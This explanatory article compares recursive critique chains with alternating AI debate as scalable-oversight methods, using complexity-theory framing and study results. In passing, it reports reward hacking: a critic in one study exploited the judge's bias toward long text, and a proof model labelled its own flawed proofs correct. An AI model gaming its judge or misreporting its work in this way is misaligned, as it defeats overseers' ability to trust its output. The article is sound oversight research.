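# Recursive critique chains compared with alternating-turn AI debate

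## How the two protocols work

Recursive critique and debate both use additional AI output to help a person check an AI system's answer when they cannot check it alone. In a critique chain, one model answers a question, a second looks for a flaw in the answer, a third looks for a flaw in that criticism, and so on, until a person or a weaker model (the final judge) rules on the last step. In debate, two models with opposed rewards take turns arguing about the answer, and the judge then decides who won. Both are approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors.

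Developers commonly tune a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), having people rate its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what scored well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave two ordinary cases where they struggle: finding every bug in a codebase and finding every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on such ratings may learn to write answers that look right but contain the kinds of errors the raters miss. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses without improving its work.

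### An answer that is hard to check

Suppose a model states that the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n. A judge with a pencil starts trying values. n = 0 gives 41, n = 1 gives 43, n = 2 gives 47, all of them prime, and the run of primes goes on without a break up to n = 39. Many people would have accepted the answer long before then. It is false. A critic who writes that n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41², has turned an endless search into one multiplication. (The multiplication is hardly needed: 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, and one more 41 makes 41 × 41.)

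*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim about the answer together with a "witness", a piece of evidence that is enough for a verifier to evaluate the claim. In this example, the witness is the number 40.

Critics also make mistakes or make things up. Suppose the critic had written instead that n = 10 gives 151, and that 151 is divisible by 7. Because 151 is prime, this is a false criticism, one that reports a flaw the answer does not have. The judge can test it by dividing 151 by 7, which is far less work than testing the original answer. A second critic can reduce the work further by pointing out that 7 × 21 = 147, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the judge only has to check one multiplication and one subtraction. The original answer is still false, even though this criticism of it was wrong.

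### Origins

Both protocols go back to 2018. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) started with answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, and imagined a system that learns to point them out. But these criticisms may also be hard to judge. A criticism may itself be flawed, so another critic would have to point that out, and there is no obvious level at which this stops. They saw debate, in which agents keep criticizing each other's arguments until the judge knows enough to decide, as the natural limit of this hierarchy of critics.

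Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned a similar recursion into a training plan called recursive reward modelling. A developer first trains an agent on a task that people can rate unaided. That agent then helps people rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. When people rate an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the helper might summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. The plan assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones at later stages.

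Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied written criticism as one way to help human evaluators. They trained language models to find faults in summaries, showed the evaluators the results, and named "critiquers of critiquers" as a possible next step. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested critiques of critiques and then critiques of those, which are the third order in the chain.

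### The critique chain, turn by turn

The order of a critique is its level in the chain. A first-order critique attacks the answer, a second-order critique attacks a first-order one. In its simplest form, a chain that stops at the second order runs like this:

1. The author reads the question and writes an answer, preferably with its working.
2. A first-order critic reads the question and the answer, and describes a flaw.
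3. A second-order critic reads all of that and describes a flaw in the critique.
4. The final judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the last critique is sound.

The judge's ruling on the last critique then determines the result of each earlier step. If the judge accepts the second-order critique, the first-order critique is rejected and the answer is accepted. Rejecting the second-order critique reverses both results. For the shortest chain, which has a single critic, Saunders and colleagues state the rule that the judge counts the answer as good if and only if the critique is not helpful. This differs slightly from recursive reward modelling, where the judge rates the answer itself and uses the critique as an aid.

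The author speaks only once, so only the second-order critic, which did not write the answer, can defend it against the false claim about 151. The critics may all be copies of the author model with different instructions, which is why the method is often called self-critique. False criticisms are a normal risk in such a chain. Saunders and colleagues required the critic to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good.

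Wen and colleagues built a wider chain. Their first-order critic reads two candidate answers to the same question, compares them, and gives a rationale along with its own choice of answer. The second-order critic reads the question, both candidates and two independent critiques, then also answers the question. Each higher-order critic reads everything from the levels below, so the last critic is in effect the judge. Wen and colleagues count every text as equal effort, so a first-order judgment takes about as much effort as three plain answers, a second-order one as much as five and a third-order one as much as seven. They argue that the extra levels should help because reviewing a complex proof directly is hard, but assessing a critique of it is more manageable, since the critic has already picked out the key steps.

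The speakers' rewards are much less settled in the chain than in debate. The steps above specify who reads what, but published versions define the rewards differently or leave them out. The models of Saunders and colleagues learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from a reward, and the protocol of Wen and colleagues includes no reward rule. If a developer trained a short chain by reward, the author's incentive, as Saunders and colleagues describe it, would be to give answers that attract no critique people judge valid. The obvious counterpart for the critic is to earn reward when people judge its critique valid.

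*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, shows how much this choice can matter. Its first-order critic learned to give each proof the score that human experts had given it. The reward did not depend on the flaws the critic named, so the critic could earn full reward on a faulty proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the problems it reported. The developers then trained a second-order critic, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and they used its feedback to train the first critic.

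### Alternating debate, turn by turn

A debate has only two agents, and either may speak several times. In Irving and colleagues' game, both agents read the question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, each with the full exchange so far in view. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then picks a winner. The judge could simply be told to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. This constant-sum reward is part of the definition of alternating debate. The game is meant for training. Once the agents have learned to play it well, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

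"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer and may well convince the judge. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt sure, the judge could choose Bali without having thought of the passport.

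Neither agent may change its position during the debate. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion with "no, Hawaii", she should have lost, since Bali was already a sufficient argument against Alaska. A complete comparison of holiday destinations would be a tree of arguments about beaches, weather, prices and much else, too large for any judge to read. The debate follows a single branch to its end, in the hope that a branch chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree.

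Suppose that in the same game Alice gives the false answer about the prime formula and Bob attacks with n = 40. Alice can reply only by denying that 41 × 41 is 1681, which the judge can check. If Bob instead attacks with the false claim about 151, Alice gets a rebuttal, meaning a reply from the agent whose answer is under attack, and uses it to show the remainder of 4. Bob may speak again, but he can dispute only the multiplication. Bringing up n = 40 at this stage would count as switching arguments, and Bob would lose even though the counterexample is correct. This rule makes sense only if training has taught both agents to lead with their best argument, an assumption that Irving and colleagues state.

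A trained version from Google DeepMind comes closer to the critique chain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both roles, Alice and Bob, on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI system doing the rating.) Only Alice proposes a solution. Bob reads the problem and solution and writes a critique, and in the longer format Alice then writes a rebuttal. Both reason in private before each turn, and the opponent and judge see only the finished text. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice's rebuttal receives the same reward as the solution.

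Without the rebuttal, this format produces the same sequence of texts as a first-order critique chain: an answer, a critique, and a judgment. The rebuttal takes the position of a second-order critique, and in the case of 151 the two could even have the same wording. But Alice gains if the judge accepts the answer, whereas a second-order critic need not, and a further turn would let Bob respond to her rebuttal.

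*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) departs from the 2018 design in several ways. It assigned human debaters to opposite answers about a story that the judge had not read, so one of them always had to defend a false answer. The debaters made their opening statements simultaneously. In each round after that, the judge also spoke, giving a probability for each answer and deciding whether to end the debate. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on their own answer, so a judge who ended at 90% to 10% gave one debater about −0.15 and the other about −3.3. The two scores do not add up to a constant, but neither debater could gain unless the other lost.

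Debates also vary in turn order. When turns strictly alternate, the second speaker can attack the first speaker's closing argument without facing a reply. However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between alternating and simultaneous turns. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, relaxed the opposition between speakers. Their critic may agree with the proposed answer, and both speakers can win.

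### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison condition to test whether an opponent helps the judge. One agent, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge asks questions, but nobody argues back. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time and doubled its length limit, so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a single unreliable expert faces a rater who cannot tell true from false.

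A consultant defending the prime formula could list 41, 43, 47 and dozens more values, all of them prime. Nobody in the conversation has a reason to mention the counterexample, n = 40, so the judge would have to think of it unprompted. Ordinary chatbot use is much like this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

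Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the forced wrong answers make this a rather easy baseline to beat. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have picked anyway, to find out whether a model that believes a wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge of it. In recent work, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, while Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the assigned form in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

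A debate also differs from a consultancy in two ways, since the judge hears a case for each side and hears each side attack the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with double consultancy, in which the same judge sees one consultant's speeches for each answer. The judge can compare the two cases, but neither consultant refutes the other, so the difference in judge accuracy between double consultancy and debate measures how much refutation adds.

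## In what sense a critique chain is a one-sided debate

Calling a critique chain a one-sided debate can mean at least three things: that the answer's author never replies, that one model or one shared reward is behind every level, or that the judge hears only one position argued. A chain may be one-sided in one of these ways but not the others, and some kinds of one-sidedness do far more harm than others.

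### Three meanings of "one-sided"

The most obvious way a critique chain is one-sided is that the answer's author cannot reply to the critique. In the single-critic chain of Saunders and colleagues, the author has no turn after the answer. The same is true of the two-turn game that Kenton and colleagues used for training in 2026, although they call it a debate, and of the shortest debates of Elasky and colleagues, where the judge reads only a solution and the critic's opening. Adding a second-order critic still gives the author no turn, but that critic can defend the answer. The first-order critic is then the one who cannot respond.

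A single model can play two roles that have different rewards. In the 2026 training runs, one model played both Alice and Bob, but their rewards were opposed. Saunders and colleagues also trained one model both to answer and to criticise. They expected this to help because a critic with the same abilities as the answerer should be able to recognise any mistake the answerer can.

The proof-writing model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closer to a single shared reward. It produces a proof and an analysis of that proof in one output, and its reward for the pair is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the analysis's score. When the developers first asked the model to do both at once, it tended to label its proofs correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The developers then had the verifier grade the analysis too, so that admitting an error earned more reward than denying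 it. The chain of Wen and colleagues has no reward to share. Their AI experiments used the same model at every level, while their human experiments randomly assigned 32 annotators across the levels.

Elasky and colleagues use "one-sided" in the remaining sense, that of a single position. A judge gets a one-sided picture when it sees only an answer, or an answer and its author's defence of it. A chain therefore stops being one-sided once a critic disagrees. But their critic is free to agree, and then the judge reads two speeches for the same conclusion. The same can happen in Wen and colleagues' chain if both candidate answers match and both critics endorse them. Consultancy is one-sided in this sense by design. A chain avoids this if its critic must always produce a critique, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, but some of that criticism will be false.

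### One quantifier per speaker

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much work they take, to compare protocols of different lengths. They replaced the human judge with a fast, reliable program, put no limit on the speakers' ability, and asked which questions the procedure would settle correctly. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The questions such a program can answer alone make up the class P.

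Now let a model propose an answer x, and let the judge only check it. Write J(x) for "the judge passes x". The question the procedure settles is whether there is an answer that the judge passes:

∃x J(x)

This is the class NP, roughly the yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a fast program can check. One of the synthetic tasks of Saunders and colleagues is of this kind. The model receives a list of clauses and has to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such values may take a very long search, but checking them takes one pass through the list. A critique of a wrong answer is a clause that fails, which a patient judge could have found without help.

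A critic becomes indispensable one step further up. The clearest short statement of that step comes from a forum thread beneath Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post announcing the proposal for recursive reward modelling. A reader there could not see how the proposal resembled a formula with alternating "there is" and "for every". If one agent splits 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums for others to solve, where does the "for every" come in? Jan Leike, the proposal's first author, replied that the helper does not divide up the task. One agent proposes a plan x, and the other proposes the largest weakness y that it can find in the plan. The person decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis. If the verdict is simply pass or fail, the first agent wins when

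∃x ∀y J(x, y)

holds: there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, the judge passes x. The second agent wants the opposite, that every plan has some weakness which makes the judge reject it. Leike noted the similarity to debate and also some differences, among them that real verdicts need not be pass or fail.

The phrase "for every" describes only a helper that looks for flaws. A helper that summarises a fantasy novel's plot for the person rating it isn't searching for a fatal flaw in the book.

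A variant of the clause puzzle shows what the extra quantifier adds. The author sets only some of the variables, and an opponent sets the rest. The opponent tries to make every clause true, and the puzzle is whether the author can choose values that leave at least one clause false whatever the opponent does. If the opponent sets 20 variables, there are 2²⁰ possible replies, a little over a million, and each further variable doubles the number. A judge working alone may have to check them all. If a critic shows one reply that makes every clause true, the author's choice has failed, and the judge can confirm this in a single pass through the clauses. Saunders and colleagues suggested a puzzle of this kind as a test case for debate, because a good critique is easy to recognise but it is hard to know whether one exists.

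A critique of the critique adds a third quantifier:

∃x ∀y ∃z J(x, y, z)

There is an answer x such that, for every critique y, there is a reply z after which the judge accepts x. A reply can expose a false criticism, such as the claim that 151 is divisible by 7. If the answer is false, there is some critique that no honest reply can answer, such as n = 40 for the prime formula. The condition on x does not specify who writes z, so it could be the author in a rebuttal or a second-order critic who has never seen the question.

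Complexity theorists call the resulting classes the polynomial hierarchy. P is at the bottom, NP is level one, and questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y" are level two. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. Theorists expect each level above P to contain problems that the level below does not.

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues used this ladder to compare critique-based training with debate. A person who rates answers unaided is at level one. Two-step recursive reward modelling, in which a trained critic assists that person, is at level two, as is two-step debate. In general, they write, n steps of either method reach level n. To reach level three, a developer would train a model to criticise critiques and have people judge its criticisms. The answer counts as a step, so the level is always one higher than the order of the last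 critique.

The two methods are at the same level, but people judge different things in each. In two-step recursive reward modelling, people judge both the answers and the critiques, so a person reading an answer with a critic's help may notice something the critic left out. The final judge in a strict critique chain rules only on the last critique, and so has no such opportunity to notice what a critic omitted.

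In the forum thread, Paul Christiano, who co-authored the 2018 debate proposal, derived the same hierarchy in a different way. Finding the action that scores highest under an arbitrary reward is as hard as any problem in NP. If the reward can call a solver for such problems, the task moves up a level, and repeating this step adds further levels. Each level comes from giving the judge a stronger assistant, whereas in debate it comes from giving an opponent one more move.

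#### When the number of turns can grow

With a fixed number of turns, both protocols stay at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains every level of the hierarchy.

One example is counting primes. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says seven. She has to support this by splitting the range, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for the upper half. Alice splits that half again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16, Alice claims one prime in each pair, and Bob picks 15 and 16. Alice must now name the prime, so she says 15, and the judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge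 has only had to do some addition and check one number. For a range of about a million, 20 rounds of halving would be enough.

Each of Alice's replies in this game denies what Bob said and also commits her to new numbers, which is how she gets caught. A second-order critic could play her part, provided that the protocol lets it make new claims about the answer rather than only judge whether the previous critique is sound. A chain that always stops at the second or third order could not play her part.

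*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) places recursive reward modelling in PSPACE alongside debate, but its proof uses recursion to break up a long computation, not to stack critics. The person does one small step of the computation, asks the model for the result of the remaining steps, and rewards the model for answers close to the one this procedure produces. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised the bound for the scheme behind that proof to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. (HCH is an idealised person who can consult simulated copies of themselves.) A long chain of critics with opposed rewards would still reach PSPACE, but by the same proof as debate.

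### What the match assumes

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies, and the match between the two protocols depends on assumptions that a real chain can easily break. The words "for every critique" mean that the answer must be tested against the best critique anyone could write, but a chain that samples one critique has tested it only against that one.

In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of Los Angeles's measures against the coronavirus stated that the city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from hotspots. Their model wrote eight critiques of the summary, and only one pointed out that the source article made no such claim. Most of the others complained about irrelevant material, and one called something inaccurate without saying what. A chain that drew one of these critiques at random would have missed the false statement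 seven times out of eight.

Sampling more critiques makes it more likely that a critic will find a flaw. If a critic has a 10% chance of spotting a given flaw, one attempt misses it 90% of the time, while 64 independent attempts all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. In its heaviest searches, *DeepSeekMath-V2* stopped early only when a proof passed 64 separate analyses. The system also labelled its own training data by sampling several analyses of each proof, then several second-order checks of every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received full marks only if those checks confirmed none of the reported problems. But extra attempts don't help if the critic has no chance of spotting the flaw, and attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent.

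*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* builds this limit into its definition of a correct answer. An answer counts as "critique-resilient" if a particular set of critics, given a particular verifier and budget, fails to produce a valid critique. A stronger set of critics might overturn the result. It seems right to read a pass from any critique chain this way, as covering only the critiques that the critics found.

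Choosing the best of many critiques is also hard. Saunders and colleagues gave their largest model pairs of answers, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and let it pick the most helpful of N sampled critiques. It got better at telling the answers apart as N grew, but levelled off below what it achieved by estimating whether each answer had a flaw. The researchers suspected that their measure of helpfulness favoured nitpicks over serious errors. If so, choosing the critique that looks most helpful may not find the y that matters.

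The error a weak speaker causes depends on its position in the formula. A bad answer passes if the first-order critic misses the winning critique, while a good answer fails if the writer of z misses the winning reply to a false criticism. Adding a weak second-order critic therefore does not make up for a weak first-order one.

No trained model plays any of these games perfectly, and Christiano called the analogy loose for that reason. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that if perfect play would solve problems that no physical machine can solve, then no physical machine plays perfectly, and safety arguments about perfect play do not cover the machines people build. Another commenter replied that the ideal case is still worth knowing, much as a learning algorithm with a proof of convergence deserves more trust than one without. Both seem right. The formulas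 can be used to rule out a protocol that would fail even with ideal speakers, but not to show that a protocol works with real ones.

The formula also assumes a reliable judge at the end, and this assumption gets more demanding as the critics improve. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one false criticism in a thousand. This hardly matters if the critic samples at random, but a critic that searches for whatever wins can find the one the judge accepts every time. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with no word limit soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. A reply z can expose a false criticism, but then the judge has to be reliable about replies.

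The match further assumes opposed rewards, because "for every y" describes a critic that wants the answer to fail. Suppose instead that author and critic both earn reward whenever the judge passes the answer. The critic now looks for the y that helps, and the formula becomes

∃x ∃y J(x, y)

If the critic shares the author's reward, the procedure tests whether there is an answer x and a commentary y that together satisfy the judge. Since x and y might as well be a single document, two "there is" steps in a row amount to one. The procedure therefore falls back to NP, the level of an answer with no critic, no matter how many such critics the developer adds. The chain becomes a consultancy with more participants. By contrast, the author's silence does not weaken the procedure in theory, as long as whoever writes z wants the answer to pass and is as able as the author.

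The formula may not need strictly opposed rewards. It needs a critic who produces a winning critique whenever one exists. A perfect critic would do this if rewarded for making the answer fail, but might also do it if rewarded for accuracy. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for example, is rewarded for agreeing with expert scores. If the answer is right, no critique should win, so a truthful critic who finds nothing wrong does no harm.

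### A chain without a contest

Wen and colleagues argue that their chain is not a debate, because debate assumes a zero-sum game and their chain does not. The judge can reject both sides and reach an independent conclusion, or accept an answer on which everyone agrees. Wen and colleagues do acknowledge that the two are structurally similar, since both follow one line of argument downwards, whereas task decomposition would solve every sub-problem and combine the results.

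They are right that their chain is not zero-sum, but the reason is that it gives the speakers no stake in the outcome. The judge's freedom to find both sides wrong is irrelevant, because "zero-sum" describes the speakers' rewards, and such a judge can still divide one point between them. The two candidate answers are separate attempts at the same question, and neither speaker has any reason to expose the other's errors. Each critic then answers the question for itself. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to "for every critique", so the results about the polynomial hierarchy do not support it. It has to depend on the separate hypothesis that judging gets easier with each order of critique.

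The freedom to reject both sides is still useful when both are wrong, since a judge forced to pick a winner would then endorse an error. Current models may not use it much. On harder questions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters mostly accepted the consensus when acting as first-order critic. It gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both candidates were right and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

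### The same texts under different names

People disagree about whether a critique chain is a debate partly because they use terms differently. The table matches up the terms by what the judge reads.

The same answer and critique can still lead to different verdicts under different judging rules. Suppose an answer reaches the right number through a faulty step, and the critic points to that step. Under the rule Saunders and colleagues give for two-step debate, the critique is helpful, so the answer fails. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the judge rules only on the final answer and should pass it.

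The last two rows show the main difference between the protocols. Alice earns reward for her rebuttal only when the answer passes, even if Bob's criticism was sound. The second-order critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2* learned to match expert ratings of the first critic's analysis, so it gains as much by upholding a sound criticism as by exposing a false one. It therefore has less incentive than Alice to mislead the judge, but also less incentive to search hard for a defence of the answer.

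| What the judge reads | Kenton and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues | Critique chain | What the last speaker wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer (∃x) | RLAIF-A | Openings-only consultancy | An answer with no critique | The answer to pass |
| An answer and the author's further defence (∃x) | No equivalent | Open consultancy | No equivalent | The answer to pass |
| An answer and a critique (∃x ∀y) | Debate-AB | Openings-only debate; the critic may agree | First-order critique; "2-step debate" in Saunders and colleagues | The answer to fail, or the critic's own verdict to prevail where it may agree |
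| An answer, a critique and the author's reply (∃x ∀y ∃z) | Debate-ABA | Proposer-critic debate, with both speaking at once in each round | No equivalent, since the author speaks once | The answer to pass; with simultaneous speeches, each side wants its own verdict to prevail |
| An answer, a critique and another critic's reply (∃x ∀y ∃z only if that critic defends the answer) | No equivalent | No equivalent | Second-order critique; C² in Wen and colleagues; meta-verification in *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Whatever the protocol rewards, which may be accuracy or nothing |

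## Whether the last judgment is easier

Each protocol is worth running only if it leaves the final judge with an easier decision than checking the answer without help. There are at least four ways to measure "easier": accuracy (how often the judge's verdict matches the known right answer), how long the judge takes, how confident the judge feels, and how much the judge has to read.

A judge can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A judge who believes a smooth but false critique will be quick, confident and wrong. Speed and short reading are useful only if accuracy doesn't fall, and confidence is useful only if confident verdicts are more often right. For debate, Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement reverses the judge's opinion, even at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

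### From a whole answer to one step

Wen and colleagues' instructions to annotators include a good example of how a critique narrows a question. Readers of an article on traditional crafts have to say which of four options does not reflect the value of passing those crafts on. One answer picks the option about farm tools. The other picks the option about medical pottery, because the article mentions pottery only for the kitchen. Two critics side with the second answer, both citing this mismatch. A second-order critic can then mostly just compare "kitchenware pottery" in the article with "medical pottery" in the option. The sample second-order critique also notes that one critic argued badly against the farm-tools option, but that this doesn't change the result.

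A critique like this points to one place in the answer but commits the critic to nothing about the rest. In a debate, how a speaker words an objection can rule out most of what they might say later. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice objects that the proof first goes wrong on page 1729, at Lemma 23.8. Bob answers that Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6 make this lemma trivial.

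The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so Alice and Bob argue until they disagree about a single inference. Suppose both accept three premises: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Bob concludes that the free functor is unique, and Alice calls this a lie. A judge who knows basic mathematics but not what a functor is can still see that Bob's conclusion follows.

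By calling Lemma 23.8 the *first* mistake, Alice has accepted the 1,728 pages before it, including Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. When Bob relies on them, she can't respond by rejecting the theorem, and then whatever it rests on.

A critique chain could borrow this rule by requiring the first-order critic to name the first mistake. The second-order critic could then rely on all the earlier pages, as Bob does. But the chain has no equivalent of Alice's agreement to the three premises. The judge in the debate can leave them unchecked because Alice had good reason to attack them and accepted them. If a chain stops at the second order, only the judge reads the second-order critique, so the judge has to check its premises or take them on trust.

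Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a flaw that the opponent misses. They also worried that in a debate of 100 statements, a judge might be able to follow only three at a time. That is enough in theory, but they thought people judging this way might make more errors.

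How hard the last judgment is also depends on where the exchange stops. A novice at the board game Go cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people. But if a second copy of AlphaZero shows the best countermove, the first copy answers it, and so on to the end of the game, the novice only has to see who has the higher score. If the game stops after three moves, the board is about as hard for the novice to judge as the first move was. A chain that always ends at the second or third order has the same problem, unless the dispute reaches something checkable by then. The false claim that 151 is divisible by 7 leads to something checkable in one step, but the argument about Lemma 23.8 probably would not. A debate with a fixed number of turns can also stop too early.

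Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment that held constant how much the judge saw. The judge was an image classifier shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge decided which claim fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible lies. With four pixels instead of six, accuracy was 48.2% with random pixels and 85.2% with debate.

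Much of this depended on the liar having to name a false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. That fits the Lemma 23.8 example, where Alice's opening claim limits what she can say afterwards. However, the players could not lie about a pixel's value, and they chose their moves by searching with full access to the judge, so these win rates don't carry over to arguments in words.

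### People judging people's critiques

Wen and colleagues tested whether judgment gets easier with each order of critique, using the paired design described earlier. Their 32 annotators all had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering, and most had worked full time as annotators. The questions were multiple choice, with 64 in each of five tasks. Two tasks came from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, two from China's civil service exam, and one from CET-6, an English test for university students. The annotators had about 20 minutes per question and could not look anything up.

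Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly at each level of the chain. It does not measure whether a critic fairly judged the critiques below it.

A second-order critique counts as five texts, so Wen and colleagues compared it with two majority votes that use about the same effort. One is a vote of five separate answers, and the other is a vote of three first-order critiques of the same two answers, also five texts in total.

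| Task (% correct) | One answer | First-order critique | Second-order critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three first-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| CET-6 English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Civil service visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |

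A second-order critique gained between 12 and 24 percentage points over a single answer, between 1.6 and 8.8 over a vote of five answers, and between zero and four over a vote of three first-order critiques. The last comparison matters most for the claim that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer. It tests whether, given two answers and three people, the third person should review the other two's critiques or write another critique of the answers. In four of the five tasks, the choice made a difference of fewer than two questions, each worth about 1.6 points.

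Wen and colleagues also checked whether critics were merely following the majority of all the earlier judgments. Doing so would have given 81.3% in mathematics at the second order, well below the critics' 90.6%, so the critics did contribute something beyond those judgments.

Third-order critiques were tested on two tasks, and accuracy rose to 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English. That is two more questions right in mathematics and four more in English than at the second order. The best vote using seven texts reached 91.2% and 63.3%, respectively. These gains are in the expected direction, but they are small for a set of 64 questions.

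Time fell most on questions that required reading a passage. A Gaokao Chinese question took 17.8 minutes to answer and 10.3 minutes to critique at the second order. In mathematics the time hardly changed, from 14.6 minutes for an answer to 14.1 for a third-order critique, perhaps because people still worked through the problem themselves. These figures count only the last person's time. A third-order verdict in mathematics took seven people about 103 minutes in total, almost the same as seven separate answers, so the process saves people time only if models write the lower levels.

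On a five-point scale, confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.0 in mathematics. In English it rose from 3.1 to 3.8, although a third of the final verdicts were still wrong.

Two features of the design could produce these gains even if critiques are no easier to judge than answers. Later critics saw more material, and they always compared a pair. Two attempts at a question are more likely to include a right answer than one. If each attempt in mathematics is right 66.3% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one of the two is right 88.6% of the time. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so the true figure is probably lower. The higher-order critics did better than 88.6%, so they probably sometimes found an answer that neither of the first two people had given. Wen and colleagues list the move to pairwise comparison among the reasons their method works.

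A cleaner test would show judges either one answer or one critique of similar length and ask whether it is sound. The experiment also had no debate condition, so it can't show whether a judge does better with a second critic or with a rebuttal from the answer's author.

### When models write the chain

In the intended use, people make the final judgment on a chain of critiques that models have written. For this test, Wen and colleagues chose questions on which the models did better than the annotators: the last two and hardest multiple-choice problems in Gaokao mathematics papers, and reading questions from TEM4, a test for university students of English. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and critiques.

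The first step, criticising the larger model's answers, raised people's accuracy from 43.8% working alone to 68.8% in mathematics, and from 34.4% to 67.2% in English. The model itself scored 63.3% and 65.6%, so people who could not match it alone still improved slightly on its answers, which is what an overseer needs to do.

The later steps helped much less. Third-order judgments were less accurate than second-order ones in three of the four combinations of task and model:

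- In mathematics with the smaller model, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 54.7%.
- In mathematics with the larger model, it fell from 70.3% to 65.6%.
- In English with the smaller model, it fell from 67.2% to 64.1%.

If these sets also had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, the drops amount to one, three and two questions. These drops are too small to show that a third order does harm, but there is no sign that the judgment gets steadily easier.

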